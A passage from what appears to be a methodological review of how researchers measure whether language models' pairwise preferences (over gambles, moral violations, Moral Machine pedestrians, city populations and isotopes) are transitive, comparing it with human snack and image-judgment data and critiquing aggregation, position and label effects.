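Even the merged counts might contain a useful check. In one gamble set, as the paper prints it, the third gamble offers a 12 in 24 chance of $4.50 and the fourth offers a 10 in 24 chance of $4.24, so the third has both the better odds and the larger prize. If this is not a misprint, a model that compares the gambles should choose the third nearly every time, whatever its attitude to risk. A model that answers by position would choose it in 10 of 20 answers. That tie could not be a sign of indifference, which is how Mazeika and colleagues interpret answers that follow position.

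### What separate results for each order would show

Testing each order separately for transitivity would not expose a model that always picks the first gamble. If the researcher lists every pair in alphabetical order, the model chooses A over B, A over C, B over C and so on, which ranks the gambles from A to E. If the researcher reverses every pair, the model ranks them from E to A. Both rankings are perfectly transitive, so the problem appears only when the researcher compares them and finds that the merged proportions match neither.

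A later study by members of the same group makes this comparison in newer models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. The violations included a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. Each represented one of seven moral principles. The researchers grouped the violations by severity into six sets and asked about all 21 pairs in each set in both orders. They turned reasoning off and read the models' probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" directly, so they did not need repeated samples.

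This gave 60 tables, one for each combination of model, set and order. The table below compares them with five averaged tables, each the mean of one model's 12 tables.

| Condition | Separate tables that passed | Averaged tables that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | 36 of 60 | 4 of 5 |
| Mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the mixture test in all 12 of its separate tables but passed after averaging. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any separate table. Wasson and colleagues call the result an "aggregation artifact". They also explain that averaging can turn a failure on the mixture test into a pass but can never turn a set of passes into a failure, because if each table fits a mixture of rankings, combining those mixtures gives one that fits the average. In contrast, tables that each satisfy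 weak transitivity can have an average that violates it, as Condorcet's paradox shows.

Reversing the order of the violations changed the ranking, or the triples that violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity set. In Grok's fourth set, both orders gave a complete ranking, but 18 of the 21 pairs had a different winner. The two rankings were nearly opposite, as they would be for a model that chooses mostly by position. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model and gave the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

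The study is strong evidence that averaging can hide disagreement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of merging the two orders, because the averages also combine six sets of different violations. A model may reasonably rank a severe case of disloyalty differently from a mild one. The researchers have published the separate probabilities, so it would be easy to average over order alone.

The mixture test is also much stricter for exact probabilities than for sampled answers. If a model chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.9999 each, and A over C with probability 0.999, the left side of the inequality is 1.0008 and the model fails, although its choices follow a ranking almost perfectly. The paper reports only whether each table passed, so some of the 47 failures may be this small. The changes in ranking between orders are more informative, particularly when most of the winners change.

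*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, a newer study of gambles by Song and colleagues, also uses probabilities read directly from the models. It tests 20 models, including the original ten, with the same gambles and formats. It reports substantial and systematic transitivity violations in many models, whereas the 2025 study found few. The change of method may explain part of the difference, because exact probabilities reveal violations that 20 sampled answers would miss.

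The newer study also varies the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. A higher temperature moves every probability toward one half, which makes the mixture test easier to pass. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.90 each, and A over C with probability 0.60. The left side of the inequality is 1.20, so the model fails. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55, and the left side falls to 0.95. The model now passes because its choices are less decisive, although its preferences are no more orderly. The temperature doesn't affect weak transitivity, because no probability crosses one half.

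### A format with more than half of the failures

In 2025, Song and colleagues merged the two orders but kept the six number formats separate. The 11 failures were spread unevenly across the formats.

| Chance of winning | Bare number | With "dollars" | With a dollar sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Percentage | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Six of the 100 Bayes factors for percentages with dollar signs were failures, compared with five of the 500 for all other formats. One table in this format, from Llama 3 8B Instruct, failed both tests, so the 11 failures come from ten tables, five of them in this format. If failures were independent and equally likely in every format, at least five of the ten tables would share a format about 9% of the time, so the concentration is suggestive, not conclusive. It may also be specific to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which produced most of the failures.

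Pooling the formats could have hidden the pattern completely. Suppose that in one format, a model chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C 20% of the time. These choices form a clear cycle, and the left side of the inequality is 1.60. In each of the other five formats, the model follows the ranking A, B, C in 70% of answers for every pair. The pooled proportions are then 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.62 for A over C. They satisfy weak transitivity, and the left side of the inequality is 0.85, so they also fit a mixture of rankings.

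A researcher who saw only the pooled proportions would have no reason to look at the format with the cycle. Analyzing the formats separately requires no extra questions, though it leaves a smaller sample for each test, and the same is true of the two orders. In Song and colleagues' design, separating the orders would leave ten answers per pair in each order, which is too few to detect small differences between the orders but more than enough to identify a model that always picks the first gamble.

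## Snack foods and image judgments: telling differing tastes from hard comparisons

Song and colleagues could have analysed the two orders separately because they knew which order had produced each answer. Economists who pool choices from many people often can't analyse each person separately, because each person may have answered each question only once, or the data may not show who gave which answer. A pooled share of 60% may then reflect noisy choices or divided tastes. Si works out which pooled tables can come from people who differ in taste but are each consistent.

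The rival explanation is that some comparisons are harder than others. A buyer can easily choose between two laptops that differ only in colour. Between laptops with different operating systems, speeds and storage, the same buyer may choose almost at random, even if one of them is much better. Si writes this as

P(x over y) = F( (ux − uy) / c(x, y) )

where F is a rising curve, symmetric around one half, and c(x, y) is the difficulty of comparing x with y. If F is logistic and c is the same for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If c can take any positive value, the choices still satisfy weak transitivity but may violate the strong form. A language model's pooled answers could therefore violate strong transitivity because the model ranks the options differently in different contexts, or because it has one scale and finds some pairs hard to compare.

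### KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks

Si's main example comes from a 2018 experiment by John Clithero, in which 31 people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's with a share of 0.84, and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with a share of 0.58. Strong transitivity would require KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks with a share of at least 0.84, but the share was 0.61. Four consistent rankings reproduce all three shares. The last three columns show how many people would choose the first snack over the second.

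| Ranking | People | KitKat over M&M's | M&M's over Fruit Snacks | KitKat over Fruit Snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 18 (58%) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 7 (23%) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 5 (16%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 1 (3%) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 31 | 26 (0.84) | 18 (0.58) | 19 (0.61) |

Nobody in this population wavers or makes a mistake. Other blends of rankings fit the pooled shares equally well. For example, 13 people could have the first ranking, seven the second and six the last, while five rank M&M's first, then Fruit Snacks, then KitKat. The shares show that some blend exists, but not which one.

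The observed shares also fit a single utility scale on which some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose everyone gives KitKat a utility of 4.9, M&M's 3.25 and Fruit Snacks 0, in Bradley–Terry units. If comparing the two chocolate snacks has a difficulty of 1, and comparing either with Fruit Snacks has a difficulty of 10 to 11, the formula gives these shares. On this account everyone values KitKat far more than Fruit Snacks, so the 12 people who chose Fruit Snacks over KitKat made a mistake, whereas if tastes differ, they chose the snack they preferred.

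### Patterns that only one explanation fits

Other pooled tables separate the two explanations. With three options, differing tastes can produce a table only if P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is between 0 and 1, which is the inequality for mixtures of rankings. Hard comparisons on a single scale can produce a table only if it satisfies weak transitivity.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Left side of the inequality | Differing tastes alone | Hard comparisons alone |
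|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No | Yes |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.20 | No | No |

In the second row, nearly everyone would have to rank A above B and B above C, which leaves too few people with other rankings to bring the rate of choosing A over C down to 0.60. A single scale can produce that rate if A and C are hard to compare. On the logistic curve, that comparison would have to be about 11 times as difficult as each of the other two. Some theories would rule this out because they treat difficulty as a kind of distance between options, so the difficulty of comparing A with C cannot exceed the sum of the other two.

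The third row is Condorcet's cycle. Three equal groups with different rankings produce it exactly. No single scale can produce it, because making a comparison harder moves the proportion choosing each option toward one half but never past it.

The last row needs both explanations. Half the population could choose with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other half with 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. Each half would have its own ranking and find one pair unusually hard to compare.

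### Checking larger tables

For larger tables, Si uses a geometric version of the same idea. A table with ten pairs is a point in ten-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each pair's proportion. Each person's choice probabilities are also a point, and pooling takes a weighted average of these points. The convex hull of a set contains every weighted average of its points. Si calls a pooled table "collectively rationalizable" under a model if it lies in the convex hull of the tables that the model allows for one person.

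In the version without hard comparisons, each person only has to satisfy strong transitivity, so people can be noisy as well as different from one another. The corners of this hull are tables in which every proportion is 0, one half or 1. A computer can check whether some weighted average of these corners reproduces the pooled table.

With up to six options, a blend of people with noisy scales can produce the same tables as a mixture of rankings. With seven or more, it can also produce tables that no mixture of rankings can. In Si's example, seven options lie on one scale. Options one or two places apart are almost tied, while choices between options further apart almost always go the same way. A mixture of rankings can't reproduce this, because people would have to split almost evenly on every close pair and still agree on all the distant ones. Wasson and colleagues tested rankings of seven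 moral principles, so a table that fails their mixture test could still come from a blend of noisy scales, or even from a single one.

Observed proportions can fall outside the hull by chance, so Si's test measures their distance from the nearest point of the hull and estimates how large a distance sampling error could produce if the true table were inside. The usual method, resampling the people and recomputing the distance many times, fails near the hull's edges and corners, where the distance's behaviour changes abruptly. Si instead shifts the observed table by enlarged resampling errors, records how the distance changes, and scales those changes back down.

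In simulations with the true table exactly on the boundary, the test wrongly rejected it 4.8% to 5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When all three proportions were moved 0.04 further out, the test detected the violation in 76% of simulations with 100 people answering ten questions each. The detection rate fell to 59% if people always repeated their first answer to a question.

### Results for snacks and images

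Clithero's participants each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks, giving 4,216 answers in total. Si's other dataset, collected by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues in 2018, contains 192,000 judgments about which of two images looks more like a reference image. It covers 40 reference images, each with 15 distorted versions, and has 40 answers per pair. The table gives the share of all groups of three or five options that break each condition.

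| Condition | Snacks, groups of 3 | Snacks, groups of 5 | Images, groups of 3 | Images, groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% |
| Weak transitivity | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| Differing tastes alone | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

For the images, Si used half of the data to find groups outside the hull and the other half to test them. The test rejected differing tastes for only one of the 22,400 groups of three and 66 of the 174,720 groups of five.

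Si concludes that differing tastes explain both datasets better than hard comparisons do, and argues that this isn't because the taste model is too flexible. The taste model fits more of the real data than weak transitivity does, even though it allows 4.8% of all possible tables for five options and weak transitivity allows 11.7%.

This comparison overstates the case for differing tastes, because chance alone violates one condition far more often than the other. Suppose 31 people flip a coin for every choice among three snacks. Their pooled shares would violate weak transitivity about a quarter of the time but fall outside the hull only about once in 1,200 times, because the hull surrounds the point where every share is one half. Some of the failures of weak transitivity in the table may therefore be sampling error among snacks that are almost tied. The coin-flippers would also violate strong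 transitivity about three quarters of the time, so some of those violations may be due to chance rather than to differing tastes or hard comparisons. Si notes that a valid test of individual transitivity that allows for sampling error is still an open problem.

### Evidence from repeated answers

Better evidence for differing tastes comes from another task in Clithero's experiment. The same 31 people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a chocolate bar called 3 Musketeers. Nine always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and never preferred M&M's to it. Six did the opposite. Another 11 either always preferred both snacks to the bar or never preferred either, and only five wavered.

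Of the 31 people, 26 were completely consistent for both snacks, but they disagreed with one another. If everyone shared one scale and found fruit hard to compare with chocolate, each person's ten answers should have varied. Some may have remembered their earlier answers, but if the comparison with the bar was easy, memory alone would not explain why so many settled on opposite answers. The image data include no comparable check and do not identify which answers came from the same person.

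Linking each person's answers can also reveal inconsistency that doesn't show up in pooled shares. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, studied a long-standing puzzle: people tend to look more cautious when they choose between two gambles than when they state how much each is worth to them. Noise and differing tastes can produce this gap even if everyone's preferences are stable, though many researchers took it as evidence that people lack stable preferences.

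Using pooled shares alone, O'Donoghue and colleagues could rule out stable preferences in only 12% of 424 recent experiments. When they linked the two kinds of answers from each person, and assumed that tastes and noise were normally distributed, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groupings of the same data. So even when differing tastes can explain pooled data, individuals' own answers may still conflict. In Clithero's main task, each of the 31 participants compared every pair of snacks, so one could check this directly by counting how many gave cyclic answers. Si's analysis of pooled shares does not do this.

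### Prompt contexts in place of people

Si's method could be applied to language models by treating each prompt context as a person. A pooled table outside the hull could not come from contexts that each follow a consistent scale, so some contexts would have to contain cycles or hard comparisons. A table inside the hull would show only that consistent contexts could have produced it.

Wasson and colleagues have already done part of this by running a mixture test on each model's separate tables and on their average. They did not ask whether consistent contexts could explain the average, because they could examine the contexts directly. Researchers choose and label a model's contexts but have to infer people's tastes. The hull test would therefore be most useful for published tables that no longer show which context produced which answer.

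The separate tables also suggest that models choose less decisively within a single context than Clithero's participants did. A model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only 8 of the 60 tables, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Hard comparisons may be part of the reason. Since 36 tables satisfied weak transitivity and only 13 passed the mixture test, at least 23 fit a single scale with hard comparisons but no mixture of rankings, although some may have failed the mixture test only narrowly.

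Another difference is that Si allows any number of tastes with any weights, while a study that averages only over option order has two contexts with equal weights. Suppose the model follows a different Bradley–Terry scale in each order. The pooled proportion for x over y is then above one half exactly when x's score minus y's, summed over the two scales, is positive. A constant position effect cancels out of this sum. The pooled majority therefore follows the sum of the two scales and can never form a cycle, however much the scales disagree. A low rate of cycles after order averaging, like the one in *Utility Engineering*, cannot show that both orders share a scale.

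The sampling theory behind Si's test also fits prompts poorly. It treats participants as random draws from a population, so resampling them shows how much the results might vary. Four wordings a researcher wrote are not a random sample of all possible wordings, so we could learn little from resampling them about the results under a fifth wording.

Labels may not capture every difference in ranking either. Chawla and colleagues still found significant violations of strong transitivity after fixing both the prompt and the option order. A model might draw a different ranking for each answer, or some pairs might be hard for it to compare. Repeating the questions was informative for snacks because a person keeps the same tastes from one question to the next. It would not distinguish between the two explanations for a model, because a model that draws a new ranking in every conversation would give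 inconsistent answers, just as it would if the comparison were hard. Applying Si's hull within a single context could help. Proportions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would rule out any mixture of rankings, including one the researcher cannot see, while 0.84, 0.58 and 0.61 would be consistent with both explanations.

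## Seven open-weight models fitted with several rankings instead of one

A language model's answers may vary because it makes errors around one ranking, or because it holds several rankings and uses a different one each time. Wasson and colleagues draw this distinction for both people and models. Most researchers who fit utility scales assume errors around one ranking. Chawla and colleagues assumed several rankings and tried to recover them from the answers of seven open-weight models. They claim that no single ranking with noise can explain these answers, even when the prompt and option order stay fixed, and that a mixture of rankings often predicts the answers better.

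### Four tasks with fifty items each

| Task | Items | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Jokes from a collection of 4,030 | Which is funnier? |
| Moral Machine | Types of pedestrian | Who should be sacrificed? |
| City populations | Large US cities | Which has more people? |
| Half-lives | Radioactive isotopes | Which has the longer half-life? |

The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a collision. The pedestrians differ in age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally. The models chose whom to sacrifice, so a high score on this task means a pedestrian gets little protection.

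The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task. The researchers wrote four prompts, using two wordings, each with and without a role for the model (for jokes, a professional comedian). They used each prompt with both option orders, which made eight conditions, and each model answered each question several times in every condition. Two random capital letters labeled the options, and the researchers discarded answers that named neither letter.

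### A test for too much intransitivity

The first claim rests on a measure of how far choices fall short of strong transitivity. The researchers sort the items by Borda score and take every triple x, y, z in that order. The shortfall in each triple is

max( 0, larger of P(x over y) and P(y over z) − P(x over z) )

If the three proportions are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, the shortfall is 0.15. If the third is 0.85 instead, the shortfall is zero. The statistic is the average shortfall over all 19,600 triples.

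Some shortfall will occur by chance, so the researchers need to know how much to expect from a model with one ranking. They fit a curve that maps the difference between the Borda scores of x and y to the probability of choosing x over y. The curve must equal one half at a difference of zero and never decrease, but can otherwise take any shape. They then simulate 1,000 tables from the curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and compute the average shortfall in each. If almost no simulated table has an average shortfall as large as the real table's, they reject the hypothesis that the model has a single ranking.

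This test is more general than testing the fit of a Bradley–Terry model because it does not assume a logistic curve. However, it uses Borda differences in place of utility differences, which the researchers justify with an approximation that works best when the utilities are close together. They do not report how often the test wrongly rejects answers simulated from a single scale, which would show whether the approximation matters.

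The test rejected a single ranking for nearly all of the pooled tables. This alone would be compatible with a model that follows one ranking under each prompt and appears inconsistent only because the researchers combined the prompts.

### The same test within each condition

To check this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the procedure in each of the eight conditions, with new Borda scores, a new curve and new simulations. The table gives the excess, which is the average shortfall in the real answers minus the average in the simulated ones. Each figure is the median over the eight conditions.

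| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.0002 | not reported |

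All 216 tests behind these figures were significant at the 5% level. The excess was positive in every condition, so pooling over prompts and orders did not create it. If a blend of rankings is the cause, the model must switch between rankings while the prompt and the order stay the same.

This is the paper's most important result on spurious coherence. Unexpectedly, separating these models' answers by prompt and order, the obvious remedy for pooling, would still leave tables that no Bradley–Terry scale fits. The size of the misfit varies a great deal, though. For Qwen 3.6 35B, the answers about city populations are so close to a single ranking that the misfit, while statistically significant, has no practical importance.

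The paper does not compare the pooled excess with the excess within conditions, so we can't tell whether pooling made the answers look more or less transitive. The constructed examples with cycles showed that either is possible.

### Letters that stay with a pair

The labels are a possible cause that the fixed conditions do not remove. According to the paper's pseudocode, the program draws two letters for each pair of items before it goes through the prompts and orders, so each item keeps its letter in all eight conditions. If a model tends to choose K over T, the item labeled K gets the same advantage every time, and swapping the order does not cancel it.

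Suppose a model has a perfect Bradley–Terry scale on which A is one logit above B and B is one logit above C, but the letters push each comparison by one logit in a random direction. If the pushes help A against B but hurt both A and B against C, the probabilities are 0.88 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.73 for A over C. Strong transitivity requires the last to be at least 0.88. Averaged over all possible directions of the pushes, the shortfall for such a triple is 0.056, which is larger than most of the excesses in the table. The table's figures also average in many triples of distant items, which a one-logit push would hardly affect.

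Nobody knows whether letters have an effect this large in these models. The paper's introduction says that the results hold after controlling for label biases, but the appendix on controls describes a label check only as something researchers could do. Drawing new letters for every question would turn the effect into ordinary noise. Anyone can run this check because the models are open-weight.

A model might also have quirks that affect only one pair. It may otherwise rank the cities correctly but always get Tucson and Fresno the wrong way round, perhaps because some text it learned from compared the two. Sampling the same question again would repeat the error, whereas the simulated tables contain only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Such quirks would therefore produce an excess in every condition, even if the model had no second ranking.

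### Strong transitivity and unequal variances

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences with independent and identically distributed noise can explain the violations. They name the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues as the most direct example of the approach they reject. However, that model's noise is not identically distributed. Its separate variances allow it to violate strong transitivity, as an earlier example showed, and the violation can be large.

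| Option | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | −1 | 10 |

The Thurstone formula gives these probabilities:

P(A over B) = Φ(1 / √0.02) ≈ 1.00

P(B over C) = Φ(1 / √100.01) ≈ 0.54

P(A over C) = Φ(2 / √100.01) ≈ 0.58

The shortfall is 0.42, although all three probabilities come from one scale.

The other options in the list determine whether the paper's statistic includes this shortfall. With only these three options, C's near-ties give it a higher Borda score than B, so the order is A, C, B and there is no shortfall. If the list also contains many options that A and B reliably beat, the Borda order becomes A, B, C and the statistic includes the full 0.42.

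In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023), like Si, study scales on which some pairs are harder to compare than others, but they require the difficulty to behave like a distance. They prove that a table of choice probabilities fits such a model if and only if it satisfies moderate transitivity. Thurstone models belong to this class even if the utilities of different options are correlated, as long as no correlation is perfect.

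Their examples include a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose the larger one 85% of the time against a rectangle of similar shape, but only 67% of the time against one of a very different shape. They split evenly between the two rectangles of equal area. Strong transitivity would require 85% in both comparisons with the larger rectangle. A mixture of rankings could reproduce these figures, but it would be strange to conclude that the inmates held several views about area, because the different shapes were just harder to compare. City populations and half-lives also have one correct order, and some pairs may be harder for a model to compare than others.

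A failure of strong transitivity also need not involve a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, whose work Chawla and colleagues adapted for their test, split preferences into a part that follows a scale and a part that runs in circles. Suppose the scale favours A over B by 1, B over C by 1 and A over C by 2. Add a circular part of size β, which favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. The preferences become

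A over B: 1 + β

B over C: 1 + β

A over C: 2 − β

Strong transitivity fails once β exceeds 0.5, but C does not beat A until β exceeds 2. Between these values the majority preferences follow the order A, B, C, with no cycle. Singh and Davidov therefore distinguish cyclic structure from intransitive preferences, and the excess that Chawla and colleagues measured is at most evidence of cyclic structure.

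Majority cycles would be much stronger evidence against the scales in *Utility Engineering*, because no Thurstone model of that kind can produce them. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly prefers to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless the cycle is due to sampling error, no single scale can fit these preferences, whatever its variances. But this is one triple in 19,600, and the example pools all eight conditions.

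According to the appendix, the researchers also computed excesses for weak transitivity within each condition, but these are not in the results table. The table's other column measures departures from a product rule that Bradley–Terry probabilities obey exactly. A Thurstone scale with unequal variances also breaks this rule.

The statistic would be relevant to such a scale if it compared P(x over z) with the smaller of the other two proportions, instead of the larger, among triples where x beats y and y beats z at least half the time. It would then be zero for the example with A, B and C and positive for any clear majority cycle. Finding evidence that there are no cycles would be harder. Toyoda's test can confirm weak transitivity, but it takes the minimum of a statistic over all triples, so it could not do so if a few items in a list of 50 were nearly tied. He leaves a version for strong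 transitivity to future work.

### A mixture with a random-choice term

As an alternative to a single ranking with noise, Chawla and colleagues propose that language models contain many perspectives, learned from millions of authors and from annotators with different values, and that each answer comes from one of these perspectives. They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and say it describes the models' behaviour, not the mechanism inside them.

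Their statistical model is a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales. For each answer, it draws one of the scales with fixed probabilities πₖ. With probability αₖ, it then flips a fair coin, and otherwise it chooses according to that scale:

P(x over y) = Σ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θₖx − θₖy)) ]

The fit includes a coin flip because models often decline to choose between two people and then say they will pick at random. Suppose the model uses one scale 60% of the time and a second scale 40% of the time, and flips a coin in a fifth of cases under each. If x is 2 logits above y on the first scale and 1 logit below it on the second, the model picks x with probability 0.80 under the first and 0.32 under the second, and the pooled probability is 0.61.

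The fit does not need a fixed number of scales in advance. A prior that favours a few large components over many small ones, known as a Dirichlet process, lets unneeded scales shrink toward a weight of zero. The researchers summarize the weights as an effective number of rankings:

effective number = exp( −Σ πₖ ln πₖ )

The effective number of rankings is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 5 when five rankings share it equally. An asterisk marks fits in which the sampling algorithm did not converge.

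| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.64* | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.00 | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.49* | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.88 | 2.81* | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
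| People | – | 2.57 | – | – |

The figure for people comes from the original Moral Machine data. The largest component accounts for 59% of comparisons and ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, roughly reverses this ranking and favors doctors, executives and people who cross legally. The remaining 15% follow a ranking with no clear interpretation. A pooled human ranking would hide the 26% almost completely. The answers came from many different people, who plausibly had different moral views.

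Gemma 4 31B has a single component on this task, and its ranking correlates at 0.68 with that of the largest human component. The older Gemma 3 12B has about two, neither of which resembles a human component. In one of them, pregnant women are among the most protected and children in strollers among the least. The two models' pooled rankings correlate at only 0.06.

### Excess intransitivity where the fit finds one ranking

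If blended rankings caused the intransitivity, it should disappear when the fit finds only one ranking, because a single Bradley–Terry scale with coin flips always satisfies strong transitivity. But the excess intransitivity was significant in all eight combinations of model and task where the effective number of rankings was 1.00.

OLMo 3 7B has one component for half-lives and an excess of 0.077, while GPT-OSS 20B has almost four components on the Moral Machine and an excess of 0.026. Over the 27 combinations with both figures, the correlation between the effective number of rankings and the excess is only about 0.3. Blending may still explain part of the intransitivity in some models, but something else must explain it in these eight cases and could also contribute in the others. Possible causes include pairs that are hard to compare, quirks of single pairs, and the letters.

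Chawla and colleagues suggest that some models had learned too little about half-lives to show systematic confusion and defaulted to one uninformative ranking. That could explain why OLMo has a single component, but not why answers based on a single ranking would be so intransitive.

### Whether the components follow the prompts

The fixed-condition test keeps the eight conditions separate, while the mixture model pools them, since its likelihood depends only on how often each item beat each other item across all prompts and orders. The number of rankings in the table therefore describes the pooled answers.

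A model that followed one moral ranking when given a role and another when not given one would have the same two components and pooled counts as a model that switched between those rankings at random under every prompt. None of the paper's appendices compares the components with the prompts. Pooling over prompts and orders cannot explain the intransitivity inside each condition, but it might explain some of the fitted rankings.

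The researchers could answer this by fitting the mixture to their existing data separately for each condition. If it still took about five rankings to fit DeepSeek's Moral Machine answers under a single prompt and order, the prompts could not be the source. If one or two rankings were enough in each condition, the components would largely come from pooling. Finding the same components in all eight conditions would also be good evidence that they are more than a convenient way to fit a table.

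For models that reason before they answer, blending could plausibly happen within one condition. The researchers sampled the reasoning anew for each answer, so one chain of reasoning might focus on age and the next on who was breaking the law. They used only the final letter and did not analyse the reasoning. They acknowledge that the components have no independent validation, and name analysing the reasoning as a way to check them. Researchers could sort the reasoning by topic, or look for matching differences in the models' internal activations.

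### Predictions for pairs that the fit has not seen

Five scales can fit almost any table better than one, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on pairs it had not been fitted to. They divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and predicted the proportions in the fifth. They did the same with an ordinary Bradley–Terry scale and with a single scale that had the random-choice term.

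The mixture did as well as or better than the single scales in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. This is the paper's best evidence for structure beyond one scale. The gains must come from something that the answers about many pairs have in common, because neither quirks of a single pair nor randomly assigned letters can improve predictions for other pairs.

On jokes and city populations, the gains were small or absent. The researchers attribute this to nearly unimodal fits, in which one ranking has almost all the weight. Their own table contradicts this for city populations, where four of the seven models have an effective number of rankings above 2. The average over all models is 2.3, almost the same as the 2.4 for half-lives, yet the additional rankings improved predictions much more for half-lives. A high effective number is evidently not enough to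 show that the additional rankings are useful.

The comparison also leaves out a Thurstone scale with separate variances, the model that matters most for *Utility Engineering*. It is more flexible than Bradley–Terry and might have captured some of the same structure as the mixture. Fitting it to the same five groups would show how much the mixture adds.

### Denver in third place and in forty-first

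The city population task gives examples of what the additional rankings can contain. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in the component with the largest weight. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples in the task. (An appendix gives 42% for the whole task, presumably under a looser definition.) Qwen 2.5 14B has a similar problem with Louisville.

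These components represent mistakes about particular cities, and they don't show that DeepSeek values Denver in two ways. Chawla and colleagues likewise attribute multiple rankings to "structured confusion" in factual tasks, but they attribute them to a plurality of values in moral and aesthetic ones. The statistics are the same in both cases, and only the subject of the task separates the two interpretations. A component on the Moral Machine might also reflect a stable misreading of a few descriptions, which would explain Gemma 3's strange ranking of pregnant women and children in strollers at least as well as a system of values would.

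A single Thurstone scale could also represent much of what happens to Denver. Suppose Denver ranks third in 41% of answers and 41st in the rest, while the other cities keep their order. Denver then beats every city between those places 41% of the time. A scale that gives Denver a very large variance, and a mean about 0.23 of its standard deviation below the others, produces the same 41%. As in the earlier example of an option that changes places, pairwise answers give little basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

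The human components are harder to explain this way because whole groups of pedestrians move together, with children and pregnant women rising while doctors and executives fall. Noise that is independent across items cannot reproduce this pattern, but correlated noise might. Chawla and colleagues list as a limitation that they cannot separate correlated noise from several rankings without a model of the correlations. Cattelan reviews models that include such correlations, and some also include a term for how one specific item is judged against another. These models can accommodate systematic intransitivity and still produce one overall ranking. Chawla and colleagues also note that a more flexible function could replace the logistic curve and account for factors such as prompt order, which the present fit ignores.

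### Similar averages of different rankings

Comparing models by their pooled rankings can mislead when each pooled ranking blends several component rankings. On the Moral Machine, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar pooled rankings, but some of their components disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar pooled rankings but share some similar components. For other pairs, comparing components gives the same result as comparing pooled rankings. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B agree on both, and OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B agree on neither.

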